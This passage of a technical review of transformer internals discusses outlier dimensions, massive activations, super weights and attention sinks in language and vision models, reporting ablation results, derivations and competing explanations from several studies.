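They then fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and removed both outliers afterwards. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. The largest drop was on a test of sentence similarity, from 88.8 to 44.7. Removing random pairs changed the scores by about one point at most.

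Dettmers and colleagues found similar damage in larger models. Setting at most seven outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by only 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also made attention less concentrated, reducing the largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20% on average.

The random coordinates are a weak control because their values are small. In the 6.7B model, ordinary values usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier has a median of −40. Setting that outlier to zero therefore usually changes the vector at least 11 times as much as doing the same to an ordinary coordinate. A fairer control would change the vector by the same distance in another direction.

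Removing an outlier can also cause damage in at least two ways even if the outlier contains no information about the text. Later blocks may use the coordinate as a constant, like a bias term, and removing a large coordinate can make all the others larger after normalisation. Replacing the outlier with its average value instead of zero largely avoids both problems. Sun, Chen and colleagues did this for massive activations and found almost no damage, but Kovaleva, Dettmers and Macocco, each with colleagues, used zero.

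Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's outliers in only the last layer had little effect on its predictions, but the loss grew as they disabled them in more of the earlier layers. This suggests that later blocks rely on the outliers.

### Information in a single coordinate

One can study what an outlier encodes by leaving the model intact and examining the vectors it produces. Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on BERT and RoBERTa sentence vectors, once with the outliers included and once with them set to zero. Zeroing the outliers changed accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points on three sentiment tasks. For example, on the film-review dataset SST-2, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% and RoBERTa's rose from 88.4% to 88.7%.

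This indicates that the outliers held almost no sentiment information that was missing from the other coordinates. They might still have duplicated information in those coordinates, and testing for that requires a classifier whose only input is the outliers.

*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) reports that a single outlier dimension can be enough to classify texts after fine-tuning. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' result, because fine-tuning changes what a coordinate represents, and they used pre-trained models without changing them.

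However, models can apparently learn to do without these particular coordinates during fine-tuning. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers before fine-tuning, the final scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points below those of the full model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a BERT with random initial weights can learn many of these tasks fairly well.

So an outlier can be indispensable to a finished model and still contain little that the model could not represent elsewhere.

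### How a large coordinate favours frequent words

Macocco and colleagues found a more specific function for outliers in the last layer. If $c$ is the final vector and $u_t$ is the unembedding column of token $t$, the token's logit splits into the contribution of the outlier dimensions $O$ and that of all the others:

$$y_t=\sum_{i\in O} c_i u_{ti}+\sum_{i\notin O} c_i u_{ti}$$

Suppose there is one outlier dimension, and it equals 20 in every context. Its unembedding entry is 0.25 for "the" and 0.05 for "States".

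1. The outlier adds 20 × 0.25 = 5 to the logit of "the" and 20 × 0.05 = 1 to that of "States".
2. These amounts are the same in every context, so "the" always starts with an advantage of 4.
3. If the other coordinates favour neither word, softmax makes "the" $e^4$ ≈ 55 times as likely as "States".
4. After "the United", the other coordinates might add 9 to "States" and 2 to "the". The totals are then 10 and 7, and "States" is $e^3$ ≈ 20 times as likely.
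5. Without the outlier, the same context would favour "States" by $e^7$ ≈ 1,100 to 1, while a context that favours neither word would leave them equally likely.

A constant outlier therefore gives each word in the vocabulary its own bias. A model that ignored context would do best to set each word's bias to the logarithm of its frequency. A word 100 times as common as another would then have a logit 4.6 higher, so an advantage of 4 is realistic.

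The outlier can also be negative, because a negative value multiplied by a negative unembedding entry has the same effect as two positive ones. In OLMo-2-13B, the outliers lower the logits of both frequent and less frequent words, but still favour frequent words by lowering their logits less.

### Evidence from eight models

Macocco and colleagues tested this on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each model read 100 words and predicted the first token of the next word. They repeated the test twice, first with only the outlier dimensions set to zero, then with only the remaining dimensions set to zero.

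| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy: full model | Without outliers | Outliers only | Different tokens predicted: full model | Without outliers | Outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
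| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

The results for the first five models fit the mechanism. Removing the outliers makes the models less accurate and widens the range of tokens they predict. When only the outliers are kept, the models mostly predict very common tokens. Pythia, for instance, predicted "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

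Macocco and colleagues also compared how often Pythia predicted each token with how often the token occurs in the corpus. When they removed the outliers, the slope of this relation on logarithmic scales fell from 1.35 to 0.74, so the model went from predicting common words more often than they occur to predicting them less often than they occur. The slope also fell in the other four models.

Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions favour common words even when a model predicts a less common one, but the other dimensions outweigh them. In contexts where Pythia predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the logit of "the" and much less to that of "States". "States" had the higher logit only because of the other 5,084 dimensions. The same pattern held for other words and for the other four models.

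However, some outlier values must vary with context, because Pythia still produced 195 different tokens when reduced to its outliers. If the outliers were perfectly constant, it would have predicted the same token every time.

The three remaining models are exceptions. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits nearly cancel out, and removing the outliers hardly affects accuracy. Removing them from Stable LM lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, but the model then predicts fewer distinct tokens rather than more, and its outliers promote no particular word. The outliers therefore matter to Stable LM's predictions, but apparently not because they promote frequent words, so the accuracy lost by removing outliers is a poor guide to their function.

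These results may seem to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the final layer do not dominate the predictions. But Timkey and van Schijndel studied older models and removed coordinates individually, whereas Macocco and colleagues removed up to 38 at once.

### Which weights produce them, and when

If outliers in the last layer are nearly constant, fixed weights should be able to produce them. Macocco and colleagues decomposed the output matrix of Pythia's last feed-forward block into its main output directions and looked for coordinates with unusually large entries. In the second direction, 25 of the 43 such coordinates were outlier dimensions. Outlier dimensions also accounted for 16 of the 52 unusual gains and 20 of the 39 unusual biases in the final LayerNorm. The source varies between models, and in Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B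 only the feed-forward matrix seems to be responsible.

Pythia's training checkpoints show that it learned to favour common words before it used outlier dimensions to do so. At step 500, it had one outlier dimension and predicted only 667 different tokens, and it predicted words such as "the", "that" and "and" too often. By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 points at the end of training. The existing bias towards common words seems to have moved gradually into the outlier dimensions. The set of outliers also changed, and only 11 of the 38 at step 4,000 were still outliers in the finished model.

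This history does not confirm Puccetti and colleagues' account, although both involve token frequency. Puccetti and colleagues related outliers in BERT's hidden layers to the frequency of the token the model is reading, while Macocco and colleagues related outliers in the last layer to the frequency of the token the model is about to predict. According to Macocco and colleagues, the earlier study observed that BERT tends to predict more frequent tokens when its outliers are removed, the opposite of what happens in Pythia. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model type and in the criterion for outliers may explain the contradiction.

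## How massive activations are produced and removed

Massive activations are easier to trace than outlier dimensions. They usually appear within one or two layers, at a few predictable tokens, and disappear shortly before the output.

### Sizes and locations

Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for massive activations by running 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through a range of models. The activations always appeared in a few fixed coordinates, but the tokens that had them varied between models.

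| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, and words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 follows the same pattern as Llama 2 13B, while Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B follow the same pattern as Mixtral. Activations in Llama 2 70B can exceed 15,000. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 3's activations exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold (about 65,500), which produced infinities and unusable gradients.

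The values hardly depend on the text. Across the 100 sequences, the two largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of its average's magnitude, which suggests that the two values rise and fall together. The four massive activations in the table's example also suggest this, because the ratio is nearly the same in the first pair (2,622 to 1,547, or 1.69) and the second (802 to 477, or 1.68). The second pair presumably belongs to the full stop or line break.

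Zeroing these four values cut Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while replacing them with their averages gave 68.94%. In the 13B model, zeroing two values raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729, while using their averages kept it at 4.88. Both models therefore depend on these values, but as constants, much like a bias term.

### Rise, plateau and fall

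Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked massive activations through the network block by block. They gave attention blocks odd numbers and feed-forward blocks even numbers.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up block | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70 and 72 (layers 35 and 36) |

The affected tokens have values of ordinary size until the step-up block adds extreme values to a few of their coordinates. These values persist because the residual stream is a running sum, and the middle blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the network, a step-down block adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the tokens to the normal range.

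If the plateau depends on the running sum, removing the residual connections should eliminate it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that massive activations still emerge in the early layers of networks without residual connections, but mostly do not propagate.

### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

Most recent models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU. It has several thousand hidden neurons, and neuron $i$ multiplies two dot products of the normalised input $h$, one of which first passes through a gate. Output coordinate $k$ is the weighted sum

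$$F_k(h)=\sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_i\cdot h)\,(b_i\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ are rows of the gate and up-projection matrices, and $w_{ki}$ is an entry of the down-projection matrix. $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to 0 for large negative $z$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues multiply the gains of RMSNorm into the weight matrices, so $h$ has length $\sqrt d$. Their derivation has four steps.

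1. In Llama 2 7B, they found that SiLU changes little at the tokens with massive activations, so they replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$. The output becomes a quadratic form, $F_k(h)\approx h^\top U_k h$ with $U_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,a_i b_i^\top$.
2. The symmetric matrix $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$ gives the same result for every $h$, so it can replace $U_k$.
3. Written in terms of the eigenvectors of $S_k$, the output is a sum of squared projections, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If $s$ is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, this leaves $F_k(h)\approx\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$.
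4. Because $s\cdot h=\sqrt d\cos(s,h)$, the result is

$$F_k(h)\approx\lambda\, d\,\cos^2(s,h)$$

The paper's own last line seems to have lost the squares. It reads $\lambda\sqrt d\cos(s,h)$, which does not follow from the line before it.

The squares widen the gap between ordinary tokens and tokens aligned with $s$. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$, so an ordinary token produces an output of about $\lambda$. A token with a cosine of 0.5 produces 1,024$\lambda$. Without the squares, its output would be only 32 times as large as the ordinary token's.

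Massive coordinates have such large eigenvalues because some of their down-projection weights $w_{ki}$ are unusually large and belong to neurons whose $a_i$ and $b_i$ are nearly parallel. If one neuron dominates, $\lambda$ is approximately $w_{ki}\lVert a_i\rVert\lVert b_i\rVert$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found such coordinates only in step-up and step-down blocks, so the same type of amplifier seems to both create and cancel the massive activations.

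All the massive coordinates of a model also have nearly the same $s$. A token that aligns with $s$ therefore triggers all of them at once, and their eigenvalues fix the ratio between any two. This would explain why the two pairs of values in Llama 2 7B have almost the same ratio despite their different sizes.

SwiGLU makes massive activations grow suddenly, but they can form without it. In models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained without feed-forward blocks, the massive activations were smaller and built up over several layers.

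### Why the first token triggers it

Almost any token triggers the amplifier when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the entries developed massive activations there, but rarely at later positions.

The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention head gives it a weight of 1. At this position, the attention block therefore applies the same linear map for every prompt, namely the product of the value and output matrices summed over heads. Training can shape this map to turn the first token's representation towards $s$. At later positions, the output is normally a mixture of several tokens' values and points in a different direction.

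A fixed linear map does not by itself send different inputs in the same direction. It could if nearly all token embeddings shared a component, such as the mean offset described earlier, and the map converted that component into $s$. The exceptions fit this idea because they are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings have stayed close to their initial random values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not test whether a shared component is responsible.

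If the model detects the first token by its attention to itself, any token that attends almost entirely to itself should look like a first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that delimiters do this:

1. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm's gains, so their largest coordinates receive the largest multipliers and they come out longer than other tokens.
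2. The greater length leads several early attention heads to give the delimiter most of its own attention, regardless of the preceding text.
3. The attention block then acts on the delimiter much as it acts on a first token, and turns it towards $s$.

This does not explain why only the first full stop or line break in a text has massive activations in Llama 2 7B, even though later full stops start from the same embedding.

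Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest why massive activations develop on these tokens during training. The first token is the only one visible from every position, so it is a reliable place to store a constant. Delimiters carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. Massive activations may appear only after a layer or more because the model must first pass on whatever meaning the token has. These suggestions are plausible but untested.

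### One layer, one coordinate or one weight

Other researchers have attributed massive activations to a single layer, a single input coordinate or a single weight. These explanations overlap more than the papers' titles suggest.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one "Massive Emergence Layer" per model, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The paper attributes the jump in activation size to that layer's feed-forward block and the RMSNorm before it. Before layer 7, the normalised vectors of the first token and other tokens have similar lengths. At layer 7, the first token's normalised vector becomes much longer because more of it lies in coordinates with large RMSNorm gains. The feed-forward block then provides most of the amplification. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so a fixed start-token embedding cannot be the source of the jump.

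Shi and colleagues' account is largely compatible with the quadratic amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues multiplied the gains into the weight matrices, so $\lambda$ and $s$ already include the contribution that Shi and colleagues attribute to RMSNorm. If we keep the gains separate, an input vector twice as long produces an output four times as large.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one coordinate of the input to the step-up block controls whether massive activations appear. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. For the first token of a random sequence, its value was 8.8, while that token's other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude. For the next four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1.

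They tested the claim by feeding the block random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved a vector's largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

They also dispute the first step of the derivation above, that SiLU hardly changes its inputs. If that were true, the vector of gate values would have nearly the same direction and length before and after SiLU.

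| Model | Cosine between the gate values before and after SiLU | Length after SiLU divided by length before |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only Llama 2 7B comes close, and it is the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues used for their main analysis. Mao and colleagues therefore derive the growth differently. They let one input coordinate $c$ take a value $x$, keep the others fixed and increase $x$. For each neuron, SiLU eventually either passes the gate value through or sets it to almost 0, depending on the sign of the neuron's gate weight $a_{ic}$. The output then approaches

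$$F_k(h)\approx x^2\sum_{i:\,a_{ic}>0} w_{ki}\,a_{ic}\,b_{ic}$$

In some models the gating coordinate must be strongly negative instead, and the sum is then over neurons with negative gate weights. For coordinate 894 of Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients across neurons, so the output is nearly a scaled copy of that neuron's column in the down-projection matrix. The other five models have two or three dominant neurons whose columns have similar shapes.

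In both derivations, the output grows with the square of the input. The objection to the near-identity assumption is also weaker than it appears from the table, which covers all the neurons in the block. A massive coordinate depends mainly on the few neurons with very large weights $w_{ki}$, and the quadratic form remains accurate if SiLU leaves those few unchanged. The two accounts would coincide if $s$ pointed almost exactly along one coordinate axis.

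Another experiment by Mao and colleagues raises doubts about whether a single coordinate controls massive activations. They overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards, including 0 and other values typical of tokens without massive activations. It fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. Mao and colleagues show that massive activations are present at +25 and absent at −25, but not whether they persist at 0. If they do, other coordinates must also be able to trigger them; otherwise, the first token can attract attention without them.

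The third candidate is the "super weight", which Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) notes that removing a single weight can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude, and places the super weight of Llama 2 7B in row 2533 and column 7890 of an early down-projection matrix. Row 2533 writes to one of the model's two massive coordinates. Column 7890 belongs to one of the two neurons that Mao and colleagues identified. We can therefore trace a path through the second layer of Llama 2 7B: input coordinate 310 activates neuron 7890, and the super weight passes its output to coordinate 2533. (*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions* calls the matrix the first one, probably because it counts layers from zero.)

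The super weight is a very large $w_{ki}$ in the amplifier. Deleting it removes most of $\lambda$ for that coordinate if the neuron dominates. The rest of the matrix also matters, since restoring the super weight in compressed down-projection matrices was necessary but not sufficient to recover the original activations.

The term "super weight" has since been used more loosely. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) applies it to as many as 8,192 weights selected by magnitude. Many of these may be unrelated to massive activations, because a large down-projection weight produces a massive activation only if its neuron also responds strongly to the right tokens.

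### Spikes in models with few attention layers

Ordinary transformers have attention in every layer, so the plateau alone does not show which layers use the massive activations. Hybrid models, such as the recent Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, are more informative because only some of their layers use full attention. Most of their layers use linear attention, which replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a running state of fixed size.

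In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined ten models that use full attention in one layer out of every twelve and linear attention in the rest. In each text, they tracked the token that received the most attention. In at least 99.4% of cases, the token's largest activation within a run of linear layers occurred in the last layer before full attention. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, layer 11 wrote a large value to one coordinate of the token's representation, the token attracted attention in layer 12, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value by adding a large value of the opposite sign.

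The rise and fall that spans a whole transformer therefore takes only two layers here. As full-attention layers become more frequent, the spikes begin to merge. In hybrids of that size based on the Gated DeltaNet design, the linear layers between two spikes retained on average 18% of the weaker spike's size when one layer in twelve had full attention, 27% with one in six and 78% with one in three. An ordinary transformer's plateau looks like the limit of this trend, with cancellation postponed until almost no attention layers remain. Su and colleagues found similar spikes and plateaus in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters.

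They also trained small hybrids with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late position. The spike moved with the layer, which is good evidence that it depends on the position of full attention rather than on a particular depth. In a 340-million-parameter model with the layer in the middle, the spike was visible after a billion training tokens and then grew stronger. Massive activations therefore appear early in training. None of these studies explains why training selects a particular coordinate or neuron, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge.

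Zeroing the first token's four largest coordinates before every full-attention layer lowered average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4% across six hybrid models. The effect varied greatly between tasks. Accuracy on PIQA, a common-sense test, fell from 70.1% to 66.8%, while accuracy on the hardest of three tests of finding a fact in a long text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%.

Normalisation does not account for all of this damage. When Su and colleagues kept RMSNorm's divisor at its original value in two of the models, the losses remained substantial. Replacing the four coordinates with channel means also reduced retrieval accuracy. This is consistent with the harmless replacement in Llama 2, because the channel means suppressed the spikes, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues inserted the average of the massive values themselves.

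Moving the model's output to a separate part of the stream does not prevent massive activations either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) added a protected channel, used only for producing the answer, to models with 160 and 290 million parameters. The first-token outlier formed again inside that channel.

### Image patches and registers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in two of three large vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, even though these models have no first token that every other token can attend to and no full stops. The massive activations appeared at fixed coordinates, as in language models, but in different patches from image to image. The third model, MAE, instead had an outlier dimension, coordinate 927, which was large for every patch.

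These values also act as constants. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero at the layer where they first appear significantly reduced classification accuracy, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues added learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The registers smoothed the attention maps and improved results on downstream tasks. Darcet and colleagues suggested that registers collect information about the whole image.

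Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed that registers hold constants instead. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations appeared only in the third of its four registers and in none of the image patches. They then replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information specific to the current image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes and stayed at 87.0% in the largest, so at least for classification, the registers' contents do not need to depend on the image.

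## From massive activations to attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations usually also receive far more attention than their meaning justifies. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to run language models on endless text. A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the text. Discarding all but the most recent tokens limits its size, but this method fails as soon as the first few tokens are dropped.

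| Model | Tokens in the cache | Perplexity with recent tokens only | With the first token kept | With the first four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 3,360 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

The content of these tokens hardly matters. In Llama 2 13B, keeping the first four tokens of a book lowered the perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40, and replacing them with four line breaks still gave 5.60. The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens and a window of recent ones, and ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens. It does not let the model use a longer context, because it discards all the tokens between the two groups.

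Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to softmax. If a head gives the first token 80% of its attention, the other tokens share the remaining 20%. Once the first token is gone, softmax scales up their weights so that they sum to 100%, and each contributes five times as much as before.

### How a large value becomes a sink

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations arise in the second layer, and heavy attention to the first token begins after that layer. RMSNorm links the two. The table shows the result of applying RMSNorm to the two pairs of massive values from the previous section, ignoring signs and gains and taking 0.2 as the typical size of the other 4,094 coordinates.

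| | Larger massive value | Smaller massive value | Typical other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, before RMSNorm | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| First token, after | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Delimiter, before RMSNorm | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Delimiter, after | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |

The two tokens differ threefold in size before normalisation and are almost identical afterwards. Their remaining differences are in the other coordinates, which RMSNorm has shrunk to nearly zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the affected tokens' representations pointed in various directions before the massive activations appeared and had pairwise cosines close to 1 afterwards. Shi and colleagues add that the direction then stays nearly the same from layer to layer.

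A head computes a token's key by multiplying each normalised coordinate by one row of the key matrix and adding up the results. An ordinary key mixes thousands of rows. The key of a token with two massive activations is essentially 55 times one row plus 33 times another, so it is nearly the same vector for every such token and every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically span only one or two dimensions. (Their account leaves out the rotation that Llama models apply to queries and keys to encode position.)

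A constant key attracts attention only if the queries point towards it, and whether they do differs between heads. In sink heads, but not in the others, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of one head of each kind, which is weak evidence because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances.

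Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the lengths of keys and their angles to queries in Llama 3 8B. The first token's key is much shorter than other keys, which would normally lower its attention scores, but its cosine similarity with the other tokens' queries is so high that it still gets the highest scores. RMSNorm scales all tokens to the same length before applying its gains, so the gains and the key matrix must shorten this key.

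The first token's score has to be much higher than the others to produce a sink. Against 999 tokens with equal scores, it needs a lead of 8.3 to get 80% of the attention. With the same lead, it would get 98% among 100 tokens and 29% among 10,000. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of the head's attention on average, and they report the share of heads that pass. That share tends to fall as texts get longer, so figures for different lengths are not comparable.

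Gu and colleagues found support for this account by feeding models a single token repeated 64 times. Llama models add no position vectors to the residual stream, so all the copies have identical hidden states and all develop massive activations. No copy stands out, and the share of sink heads in Llama 3 8B fell from 99% to 0%. GPT-2 XL adds a different learned vector at each position, and its share of sink heads fell only from 77% to 62%.

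Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with different numbers of dimensions per head. More dimensions should make it easier to separate the constant key from ordinary keys. Sinks appeared in 11% of heads when the model had 512 heads of 8 dimensions, and in 46% when it had 32 heads of 128 dimensions.

Once massive activations dominate the normalised vector, their size matters little for attention sinks. Turning off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 34%.

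### Attention that adds almost nothing

A head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is also much shorter than the others. Suppose it has length 0.1 while ordinary values have length 1. A head that gives the first token 90% of its attention then has an output no longer than 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, so it changes the residual stream very little.

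*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that opens every text. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the opening token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

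This suggests that sinks let a head contribute almost nothing to the output. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must distribute its full attention even when no token is relevant. If so, sinks should become unnecessary once a head's output can be reduced in another way. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one, and found no sinks in models with up to a billion parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current hidden state. The share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 6.4% with no change in perplexity. A gate with a fixed value left the share at 41.3%, so the gate apparently has to vary with the text to replace most sinks.

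OpenAI's GPT-OSS complicates this explanation. Its heads have an extra learned score in the softmax that absorbs attention without adding anything to the output, so a head can already output almost nothing without a sink token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, still found sinks on the first token, particularly in the middle layers. They suggest that the model uses this token to supply a constant, which the extra score cannot do because it has no value vector. They also report massive activations on this token, whereas Qiu and colleagues found none on GPT-OSS's real tokens. The two studies may have used different criteria.

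### A constant in the attention formula

Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias. In a causal model, the first token's hidden state cannot depend on later tokens, and massive activations make it nearly independent of the first token's identity too. Its key is therefore a nearly constant vector $k^*$, and the score $q\cdot k^*$ depends almost entirely on the query $q$. Other tokens need scores close to this one to receive much attention.

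The line-break experiment fits this description, and so does the finding that 91% of the heads in Llama 3 8B still had sinks when the input was random tokens. A key bias describes the mechanism but not its purpose, so it is compatible with heads that do nothing.

Some researchers think that sinks hold information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement between two studies, one treating the sink as an empty position and the other as a place where the model stores information for later. The first token can hardly serve as such a store because it cannot receive anything from the tokens after it, but sinks later in the sequence could. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some models have additional sinks whose properties differ from those of first-token sinks, but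 it does not establish why they form or whether they affect the generated text.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks, which let many heads do nothing, help a deep model by slowing the rate at which its token vectors become alike. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more similar. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or nonlinear functions, they converge exponentially fast with depth.

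They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\;\le\; C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

A path is a chain of tokens, one per layer, that leads from $i$ to $j$. For each step, $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight summed over the $H$ heads, plus $1/H$ if the step stays on the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can magnify a change. In a model with one head that puts 80% of its attention on the sink, at most 0.2 remains for a step between two ordinary tokens, so a path with three such steps has a weight of at most 0.2³ = 0.008. The attention on the first token carries no information from $i$, because the first token cannot attend to later ones.

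The bound treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes them. It is only an upper limit, so removing the sink allows more mixing but does not guarantee it.

Barbero and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread. When they removed the opening token, the change spread much further and attention became smoother, as they had predicted. But the model had learned to rely on that token, and StreamingLLM's results show that a model can break down without its sink. The change might have spread further simply because the model was malfunctioning.

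If the argument is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues reported evidence for both predictions, from the Llama 3.1 family and from models they trained themselves. They found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. But Gu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in five families and found that sinks grew with model size only in Pythia.

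Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the positions that counted towards the training loss in their 7B model:

| Positions that counted | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
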